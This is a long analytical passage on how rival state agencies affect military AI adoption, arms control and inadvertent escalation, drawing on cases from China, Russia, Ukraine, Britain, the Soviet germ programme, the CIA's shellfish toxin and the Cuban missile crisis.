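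The most mundane explanation is probably right. The China scholar Michael Swaine said in an article republished by CNAS (2011) that factory engineers largely set the dates of test flights. In *China's Assertive Behavior*, he argued more generally that party leaders approve major weapons programmes but almost certainly do not hear about individual tests in advance, and that no office checks military activity against diplomacy. Hu is more likely to have known about the satellite test, given its importance. There is no evidence in either case that anybody disobeyed an order, as the Kwantung Army did.

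Gates came to think that Xi had consolidated too much power for the excuse of a rogue military to be believable, according to The Diplomat (2014). The excuse had suited both governments because it let them treat a provocation as somebody else's mistake. But Xi may control his generals and still not hear about small operations. The commission might never discuss a contractor's AI agent inside a foreign company's network, which is easier to overlook than a satellite test.

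### Russia's overlapping services

Vladimir Putin has kept several armed bodies that could check one another. In 2016 he created a National Guard outside the defence ministry and put his former chief bodyguard in charge. The Kremlin also let the Wagner mercenary company grow into a rival of the regular army. De Bruin's mechanism depends on soldiers choosing to resist, but when Wagner marched towards Moscow in June 2023, hardly any ground troops tried to stop it. Wagner turned back after a negotiated deal.

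Russian intelligence services also overlap abroad. In 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike found two Russian groups in the network of the US Democratic National Committee. The US government later linked one to the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and the other to military intelligence, the GRU. The SVR's hackers had been there since the summer of 2015 and the GRU's since April 2016. CrowdStrike saw no sign that the groups cooperated, and both stole the same passwords. It said Western agencies would almost always take some steps to avoid interfering with each other first.

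The FBI had warned the party about the SVR's group months earlier, but the party did not bring in CrowdStrike until the weeks after the GRU broke in. The firm then expelled both groups. If the GRU's activity exposed them, the lack of coordination lost Russia a covert source. But the GRU also got documents that it could publish, so the Kremlin may have considered the duplication worthwhile. Compartmented programmes, which only named people know about, could have caused the same collision without any hostility between the services.

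In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, GRU hackers hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya had no narrow trigger like the one that limited the harm from Stuxnet. It is not publicly known whether the Kremlin approved an attack on that scale, or whether the GRU expected the code to spread so far.

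Russia's publicly known use of AI for hacking appears more limited than China's. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LAMEHUG, which used a Chinese language model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to the GRU. LAMEHUG is far less capable than an agent that plans an intrusion.

Russian officers at first treated drone specialists as ordinary infantry. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died in an assault after recording a video saying their commander had broken up their unit. By then the defence ministry had set up Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends its own teams to the front to hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. In 2025 Putin ordered a separate branch for unmanned systems. Rubikon now operates alongside that branch and the drone units of ordinary regiments. There is little public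 evidence about how they divide the work, and none that Putin designed the overlap to prevent a coup.

### Ukraine's services and their drones

Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, answers to the president, while military intelligence, the HUR, belongs to the defence ministry. Both built explosive sea drones. The SBU's Sea Baby hit the bridge to Crimea in July 2023, and the HUR's Magura sank Russian warships in early 2024. Russia's fleet had to defend against both designs, and neither service had to wait for the other's approval.

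The lack of coordination has also been deadly. In March 2022 Denys Kireyev, a banker who had joined Ukraine's delegation at talks with Russia, died while the SBU was trying to detain him as a suspected traitor. The HUR said he had been working for it.

In 2024, two years before Hegseth announced AutoWarCom, Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its military. Other agencies kept their own drones. In June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and struck bombers at several air bases. The SBU said some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route and exploded on reaching their designated target.

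In most Ukrainian drones with AI guidance, a pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming tends to break the link. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Reliable figures on how many drones carry such software are scarce, but Ukraine's heavy recruitment of pilots suggests that it still depends mainly on people.

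### Points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine's government influences units that answer to different superiors by awarding them points for hitting targets. A unit must submit at least two videos of each hit, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Once the hit is confirmed in DELTA, the military's battlefield data system, the unit can spend its points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. The first unit to use the shop got its drones in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports that manufacturers sell more than 800 products there and that Washington has built a similar marketplace for the US military.

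The point values are secret, but Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. An enemy drone pilot is worth twice as much. In spring 2025, more than 16,000 points would buy about 1,000 small attack drones, 100 heavy bombers and 40 reconnaissance drones, United24 Media reported. In less than a year, over 400 units used points to order more than 500,000 drones, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The equipment they ordered cost 33 billion hryvnias, roughly $750 million.

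United24 Media notes that points add to the drones that units get from central supply. This gives small differences in skill a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone costs 4 points and every unit receives 100 free drones a month and uses all it has. If a casualty earns 12 points, each hit buys three new drones, and a unit that hits with a share *p* of its drones settles at 100 ÷ (1 − 3*p*) drones a month. If a casualty earns 6 points, the formula is 100 ÷ (1 − 1.5*p*).

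| Share of drones that hit | Drones a month at 6 points per casualty | Drones a month at 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118 | 143 |
| 0.2 | 143 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 182 | 1,000 |

At 12 points, a unit that raises its hit rate from 0.2 to 0.3 ends up with four times as many drones. Above a hit rate of one in three, its supply would grow until the ministry's money ran out. Units therefore have a strong reason to adopt AI guidance, even without orders, if it helps them hit more often. The ministry has also promised significantly more points for new ways of using technology, according to UNN.

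Officials can influence which targets units attack by changing the point values. In autumn 2025 they doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. Ukrainian officials put Russian casualties at more than 35,200 in April 2026. The new values may have contributed, but so did Russia's high-casualty infantry tactics, and analysts told the Post that the casualty figures are hard to confirm.

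The scheme can also distort what units do. Crews have less reason to spend a drone on something useful that earns few points, or to tell a neighbouring unit about a valuable target. Units in quiet sectors may fall behind on points. The ministry has filled some gaps by adding points for reconnaissance, snipers and ground robots. The Post describes a video in which a Russian soldier threw up his hands and ran as a drone approached. It is unclear whether he was trying to surrender, but a pilot whose unit earns points for casualties has little incentive to check.

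Most of the evidence that the scheme works comes from the people who run it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) reports the ministry's count of 820,000 targets hit in 2025. In the President of Ukraine's *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones* (2026), President Zelensky said that drones destroy more than 80 per cent of targets, but that would probably be true without the points scheme too. The video rule improves monitoring because commanders can see what a crew did, though only after the strike.

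### Britain's merger

Britain tried to settle rival claims to offensive hacking by creating the National Cyber Force in 2020. The force combines staff from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry and other services. The foreign and defence secretaries share authority over it.

In a chapter of MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues' *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), Neil Ashdown calls the force a bureaucratic "fudge", a compromise that was nobody's first choice. It doesn't have its own email domain. Ashdown thinks the compromise worked because Britain's security establishment is small and the people involved already trusted one another. Britain had no public fight like the American one over whether to separate Cyber Command from the NSA, but British officials made most of their decisions in secret, so a private fight could have gone unnoticed.

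The overlap continued after the merger. In 2025 the defence ministry set up a cyber and electromagnetic command. Carolyn Swinney, a serving air force officer, writes in the same collection that it now sets the National Cyber Force's military priorities on behalf of the chief of the defence staff. The two ministers still answer for the force, which also works on counterterrorism and organised crime. A general who wants help with a military campaign may therefore compete for the same hackers as an intelligence officer who wants to disrupt a criminal gang. Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, asks what the force's fundamental role is and doubts that it can be the only British body doing this work.

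Researchers have almost no primary evidence about the force's operations, so its use of AI hacking agents is unknown. The force paid for the collection, although the contributors criticise the force.

### Speed and control in the four countries

| Country | Speed of adoption | Control | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Hackers used an AI agent by September 2025 | Strong over generals and major programmes, weaker over contractors and individual tests | Leaks, foreign analysts and one company's account |
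| Russia | Drone units grew quickly after a poor start, and known AI hacking is limited | Putin can reorganise agencies, but there is little sign of routine deconfliction | Almost nothing public on what the Kremlin approved |
| Ukraine | Very fast for drones, with partial AI guidance | The ministry sets rewards and checks videos after strikes | Officials who promote the scheme supply most figures |
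| Britain | Unknown for AI hacking agents | Two ministers share formal authority | Secrecy, and research that the force funds |

Ukraine's speed fits the idea that competition between agencies speeds adoption, but Ukraine is also fighting for survival, and Russia sped up during the same war under a very different government. Comparing whole countries therefore cannot separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of fearing defeat. The sea drones are somewhat better evidence, because the SBU and the HUR faced the same enemy and still built separate weapons. The Democratic Party hack and Kireyev's death suggest, as the American record does, that overlapping agencies interfere with each other when nobody has both the authority and the information to stop them. A strong president does not guarantee either.

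## Arms control: bargaining inside the state and hidden programmes

A treaty that limits weapons needs the consent of the agencies that own them, or at least their obedience once the government has signed. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described such bargaining as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At one level, negotiators from different countries reach a provisional agreement. At the other, each seeks support at home, which may mean legislative votes or the private agreement of generals and ministers. A government's win-set is the range of agreements that every domestic player with a veto would accept. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

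### One agency with a veto

Suppose a government is negotiating a treaty to limit autonomous weapons, with strictness measured from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Three agencies must consent to the treaty.

| Agency | Treaties it accepts | After a payment to the intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Army | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Intelligence service | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
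| All three | None | 3 to 4 |

The foreign ministry and the army would accept anything from 3 to 4, but the intelligence service will not go above 2, so the win-set is empty: no treaty is acceptable to all three. If the other country will accept nothing below 4, the government's leader has to offer the service something, such as a larger budget or a new mission, that makes a treaty of 4 better for it than no treaty. If the service takes the offer, the two countries can sign at exactly 4.

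The army may notice that the service was rewarded for holding out, and claim that its own limit is really 3. Diplomats can use the same tactic abroad. Putnam, borrowing from the strategist Thomas Schelling, pointed out that a negotiator with a small win-set may get better terms. If the other side were willing to settle for 3, a diplomat who could convince it that the generals would refuse 4 might get 3. So both agencies and diplomats have reason to exaggerate what the people behind them will refuse, and foreigners cannot easily check.

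Putnam also distinguished two ways a government can break a deal. It defects voluntarily when it gains by cheating, and involuntarily when its leaders cannot win enough support at home to keep the deal. Putnam was thinking mainly of treaties that fail to win ratification. An agency that secretly continues a banned programme after ratification creates a similar problem, except that the leaders may not know their government has defected.

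### What the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a well-documented case of a government paying its own military to accept a limit. President Kennedy had wanted to end all nuclear testing, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground tests legal. The Chiefs told the Senate that they could support this treaty with four safeguards:

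- a large and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the treaty broke down
- better means of detecting Soviet violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy accepted all four and gave the Senate's leaders written assurances. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19.

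The safeguards helped prolong the testing that Kennedy had hoped to end, although the Soviet Union was also testing underground and the Chiefs would have pressed for tests anyway. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests over the next three decades, more than twice as many as before the treaty. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the design of new warheads. The Chiefs had less room to refuse the treaty than the table suggests. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, testified that he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already signed it.

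A government could win its generals' consent to limits on autonomous drones by spending more on AI hacking agents, which the main treaty talks do not cover. The treaty might still be worth having, but an observer who counted only drones would overestimate its value.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it has no inspections.

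Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described the bargain in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow*. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a treaty for its propaganda value, but the military objected. The military eventually answered that Moscow might as well sign, since nobody could check. It refused to give up its stocks, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, approved. In Putnam's terms, the military consented to the treaty in exchange for permission to break it.

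A faction of scientists also wanted the programme. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics, and Soviet biology was far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), think he also saw military money as a way to rebuild his field. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers authorised the work in secret decrees. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat, which on paper was a civilian body that made medicines and vaccines. The defence ministry set Biopreparat's military tasks and kept its own older laboratories.

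Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, few of whom knew its whole purpose. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it told outsiders it did civilian biotechnology and told many of its staff they were working on defences against foreign germ weapons. Most of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad seem not to have been told Biopreparat's real purpose.

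In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the secret programme when he defected to Britain while in Paris in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990. Alibek says that he had drafted an order that spring for Mikhail Gorbachev to end the offensive work, and that the head of Biopreparat added a paragraph telling the agency to keep its plants ready for production. If so, Biopreparat got Gorbachev to sign an order that preserved its production capacity, although he had decided to end the offensive work.

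It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew about the programme. Alibek wrote that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for it in 1986. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on a Soviet official's papers, describes a May 1990 letter in which the Politburo member responsible for military industry gave Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but a scientist in Siberia let slip that the staff worked on smallpox. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, privately admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the programme existed, and in April he banned it by decree. The defence ministry never let foreign inspectors into its own biological laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can say how fully they complied with the ban.

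### Eleven grams of shellfish toxin

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army had prepared a small stock of toxins for the CIA at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 1975 the agency found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a few milligrams of cobra venom in one of its Washington laboratories. The Senate's Church Committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, held its first public hearings on the discovery.

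Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, testified that he and two colleagues had decided to keep the toxin. He had read Nixon's order as covering only the Defense Department's weapons, and the toxin was expensive and hard to make. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, said he had given an oral instruction to comply. Gordon said the instruction never reached him, and there was no written order. The committee concluded that the CIA had kept the toxin in violation of the president's order.

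Far fewer people were involved than in the Soviet case, and there is no sign that they planned to use the toxin as a weapon of war. But the case shows that a leader can sincerely give up a weapon while part of the government keeps it. When the United States signed the convention in 1972, the toxin was still in the CIA's laboratory, and Nixon apparently did not know.

Foreign governments should respond differently to the two kinds of deception. The Politburo was deceiving other states, so threats and sanctions aimed at it might have changed its mind. Nixon did not know about the toxin, so threatening him would have been pointless, but telling him would probably have ended the matter quickly. Biopreparat in 1990 involved both kinds, because Soviet leaders had created it and its managers were by then misleading at least one of them. A foreign government that catches a violation usually cannot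 tell which kind it has found, and a guilty leader will blame the agency.

The toxin was in a vault that somebody could open. If a president promised that a drone would always wait for a human to approve its targets, a unit could keep an older version of the software that did not wait, without leaving a physical stock to find.

### Inspections that show too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection, the usual remedy for cheating, often prevents agreement. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack it. If the access needed for verification would reveal too much to be safe, both sides keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence for this in great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War,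 and in Iraq's resistance to inspectors after 1991. The failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 also fits. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow, which regarded inspection as spying, offered two or three.

In an invented example of the trade-off, each side gains 2 from a treaty. As in the earlier calculation for disobedient officers, cheating adds 3 whether or not anyone notices and getting caught subtracts 10, so each side complies when the chance of detection is at least 0.3. Inspections have an openness between 0 and 1, and the secrets they reveal reduce the inspected side's gain by 5 times that openness.

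| Weapon | Chance of detection | Openness needed | Cost of revealed secrets | Treaty worth 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Equal to openness | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Weapon software | Half of openness | 0.6 | 3 | No |

Limits on autonomous software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. A satellite can count silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for a human. To confirm the setting, an inspector would need to examine the code and perhaps the model that recognises targets, and an enemy who knew how the model works could design ways to fool it. A unit could also load different software after the inspectors left. The problem is worse for AI hacking agents, because an unknown flaw in a network loses most of its value once the other side learns about it and repairs it.

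Cryptography may help a little. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and later check that a weapon still carries it, without reading the code. Someone would still have to examine the program before approving it, and each check shows only what the weapon carries at that moment. It may be better to limit how armed forces use weapons instead of what they own, because victims, wreckage and video provide evidence of use without inspection. Such limits would do less to stop an arms race, and it would be hard to prove from wreckage whether a human had approved the target.

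Coe and Vaynman write about states, but within each state the agency that holds the secrets usually decides how much disclosure is too much. During the arms talks that began in 1969, a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans to stop discussing details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. An agency with that much control over information can veto an inspection for reasons its country's diplomats are not allowed to examine.

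### The talks in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. These talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so they exclude AI hacking agents. The members decide by consensus, so a text must fall within all 128 states' win-sets. If each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent.

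In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). This let states work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group had to finish by September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Washington had formally approached at least six governments to win support, and cited a senior diplomat who said the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The group adopted its report on September 4, its chair later told delegates, according to a UN transcript (2026). The Dutch foreign minister called the result an important step, but campaigners accused leading countries of dragging their feet (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

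The Washington Post later described the last day of the talks, using documents and three people familiar with them. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), by a reporter for China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the Post's findings. With the UN cameras off and outside observers gone, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that states consider ethics when using them. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) leads with the removal of another requirement, that humans review the targets AI selects.

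The deletions are odd, because the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons contains similar provisions. Any army wants predictable weapons. After Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively stopped using them for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, according to Paul Scharre in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). The Americans may have objected to making their own rules an obligation to other countries. The timing suggests another motive, since Hegseth was under orders to rewrite the directive, and a delegation would not want to promise abroad what its defense department might soon drop.

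The November review conference was supposed to decide the next step. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the chair proposed two years of talks on a legally binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

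On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers such as the European Union, so the talks went on informally to avoid its veto (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions. By 3.30 a.m. they were only to "elaborate" one, and the prohibitions had been removed.

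Delegates said informally that Russia was playing a two-level game. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any "negotiations". That could have been true, because a diplomat in Putin's system would be unwise to improvise. But a negotiator following Schelling's advice would also claim to have no room to compromise, and the other side made repeated concessions to the Russian delegation. The United States needed no such excuse, since it had said openly that it preferred guidelines.

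The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and states will decide the legal form afterwards. Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the agreement was better than nothing. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it significant progress, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. The critics have the better case on the main point, because any state can use the same veto again in 2028.

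The UN General Assembly, by contrast, votes by majority. In 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Computer Weekly). In 2024, the committee vote was 161 to 3, and the full Assembly then passed the resolution by 166 to 3 (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The count was 156 to 5 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the campaign's headline for 2026 is *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that one.

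### Who wants limits

Governments present a single position in Geneva, so there is little evidence about individual agencies. The US State Department launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The Pentagon could accept it easily because it resembled the Pentagon's own directive. In 2026 the pressure for tighter limits came mainly from senators, while Hegseth and the White House wanted fewer obstacles. The United States voted for the General Assembly resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025. Over that time the presidency changed hands while the career staff at the two departments changed much less, which supports Krasner's view that the people at the top matter most.

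China's foreign ministry has proposed banning what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, roughly those that nobody can stop once launched and that keep changing themselves. The PLA is unlikely to want such a weapon. Neither ministry's proposal would have restricted its armed forces much, so each government could support limits in public without offering its generals anything in return.

Russia's foreign ministry does the blocking in Geneva, and no Russian agency has publicly asked for a binding treaty. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a hybrid text and Germany an "international instrument". Public reports do not show whether defence ministries set these positions.

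American and Chinese officials also discussed AI directly in Geneva in May 2024. China's list of participants included the foreign ministry and several technology and economic agencies but not the armed forces. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easy to make because it matches what both militaries say they want, and neither side can verify it.

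Some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of AI arms control in the summer of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, said Beijing seemed more interested in this than in nuclear arms control because it recognised that it was behind. Trump said AI would be on the agenda when he met Xi in Washington in late September, but had not explained what he wanted. It is unclear who on the Chinese side, other than Xi, could commit the PLA to an agreement.

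### When rivalry helps

Rivalry inside a government can also help arms control, because an agency may be glad to see another lose its weapons. For example, Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the policy review that led Nixon to renounce germ weapons, according to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons, but these belonged to the Army's small and unfashionable Chemical Corps, and no powerful service saw them as central to its mission. Similarly, pilots might quietly welcome a limit on cheap drone swarms, especially one that exempted the uncrewed wingman for their own fighters. A treaty with that kind of support would cover the weapons with the least powerful defenders in government, and these may not be the most dangerous ones.

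Officials who leak can help too. The Washington Post learned about the September deletions within weeks, although the meeting was closed. Pasechnik exposed a programme that governments had been unable to explain using satellites and spies. But disclosure can take a very long time. If, for illustration, 1,000 people knew what Biopreparat was really for and one of them defected in 15 years, the rate was one defection per 15,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 50 that maintained forbidden software would keep its secret for about 300 years on average. This estimate rests on one defector and a guess about how many people knew, and leaving was much harder for Russians in the 1980s than it would be for a programmer in Virginia. Even if the programmer were twenty times as likely to talk, the expected wait would be 15 years.

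## Escalation: how rivals read the acts of one agency

Governments that cannot inspect each other's weapons judge each other's intentions partly by what their forces do. They can misjudge those intentions when one agency acts without the rest of its government, because foreigners tend to assume that the leaders ordered the act. The result may be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies through acts that the leaders did not intend as escalation. This can happen in at least four ways.

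| Route | What happens in one country | What its rival may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Misread signal | A unit does something provocative that the leaders did not order or did not know about | The leaders are making a threat |
| Collision | Two agencies' operations interfere with each other, and one does damage nobody planned | The other government has attacked |
| Spying mistaken for attack | An intelligence agency breaks into a network only to read it | The other government is preparing to disable the network |
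| Lost pause | A unit with delegated authority responds to an incident before its leaders hear of it | The other government has chosen to fight |

### What the leaders knew in October 1962

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein in the Pacific. The command had scheduled the test before the crisis, but its forces were now on their highest alert short of war, and crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Scott Sagan, who described the launch in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), thought that senior officials in Washington had not known about it. The Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a launch, so Khrushchev probably didn't know either, but better Soviet sensors might have made the test more dangerous.

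The next day Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. He was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights obscured them and he strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, and little except the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing. Strategic Air Command could follow the flight because the Americans were intercepting Soviet radar reports, but Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, did not hear about it until more than an hour after the plane had crossed the coast.

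For a while, Soviet air defences knew where the plane was but not why it was there, and Kennedy knew neither. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber", and asked whether the flight was a provocation. Kennedy replied that he regretted the flight.

On the day of Maultsby's flight, a Soviet missile also shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet generals in Cuba had decided to fire without asking Moscow, but Kennedy and his advisers took the attack as an escalation by Moscow.

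Kennedy did know about the US Navy's signals to Soviet submarines. McNamara told him on October 24 that the Navy planned to drop small practice charges to tell submarines to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine captains later said it never reached them. On October 27 American ships dropped charges around the submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with Moscow, had low batteries and was unbearably hot. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubted parts of this account. But B-59 did carry a nuclear torpedo, and neither Kennedy nor the sailors dropping the charges knew it. An order from the top can still be misread if the other side's bureaucracy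 does not pass on the explanation.

How much a government should infer from an incident depends on how often it thinks the other side's units make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is planning an attack, and that a rival planning one would cause a suspicious incident 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Chance that a rival with no plans causes such an incident by mistake | Chance, after an incident, that the rival is planning an attack |
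|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% |

A leader who believes that the other government acts as one mind is in the top row, and one who has read Allison is further down. Khrushchev's own forces had just fired a missile without his approval, which may be part of why he asked about the U-2 instead of assuming the worst. But a government that expects mistakes is easier to fool, because it is more likely to mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Neither side has much of a record with autonomous weapons or AI hacking agents from which to estimate the first column.

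### The website that two agencies wanted

The best-documented conflict between American agencies in cyberspace took place in 2008. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010; also run by NBC News as *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain*) draws on interviews with four unnamed former officials. To monitor extremists, the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up an online forum for them, which led the Saudis to arrest some of its users. But dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq each month, and American commanders believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on their troops. General Ray Odierno, the top commander in Iraq, asked for the forum to be shut down.

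A task force from the Defense and Justice departments, the CIA, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Council debated the request. The CIA said that closing the forum would lose valuable intelligence. The NSA, under Keith Alexander, argued that closing it was a legitimate way to defend troops. They also debated whether this was a covert action, which would have to be reported to Congress's intelligence committees, or a traditional military activity. The military's argument that soldiers were dying prevailed, and a military unit at Fort Meade attacked the site as a military operation.

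The attack also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The Americans had told some Saudi officials in advance, but several princes were furious, and American officials had to placate the Saudis and the Germans. A counterterrorism official said the extremists moved to other sites, as the CIA had predicted.

The agencies knew about each other's operations and discussed them at length, so this was not a failure of deconfliction in the usual sense. The task force even considered possible damage to other networks. But the agencies had incompatible aims, and the people who carried out the attack did not expect its side effects. The foreign governments it angered were friendly and could complain to someone they knew. If some of those servers had been in Russia or Iran, officials there would have seen an American attack and known nothing about the argument that preceded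 it.

### When spying looks like preparation

A hacker first needs much the same access to spy on a network as to damage it, so a defender who finds intruders before they do any damage cannot easily tell which they intended. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) considers this problem for nuclear weapons. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system during a war might mistake spying for the start of an attack on its deterrent, and feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them.

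The problem gets worse when the same satellites and communications serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, which scholars call entanglement. Jacquelyn Schneider explained it in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). In the Cold War, both sides knew that certain satellites existed to detect nuclear launches and that attacking them would be very dangerous. AI can now improve warning by combining data from many sensors, some of which also track weather or shipping. But an agency that interferes with one of those sensors for an ordinary military purpose may not realise that its rival also relies on it for nuclear warning.

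Officials have sometimes distinguished espionage from attack well. In 2008 the malicious software Agent.btz got into American military networks. According to Lawfare, the military's offensive cyber unit proposed responses that reached into other countries, and senior officials rejected them because the intrusion looked like espionage. But the officials had time to think, and the United States was not in a crisis with the country they suspected.

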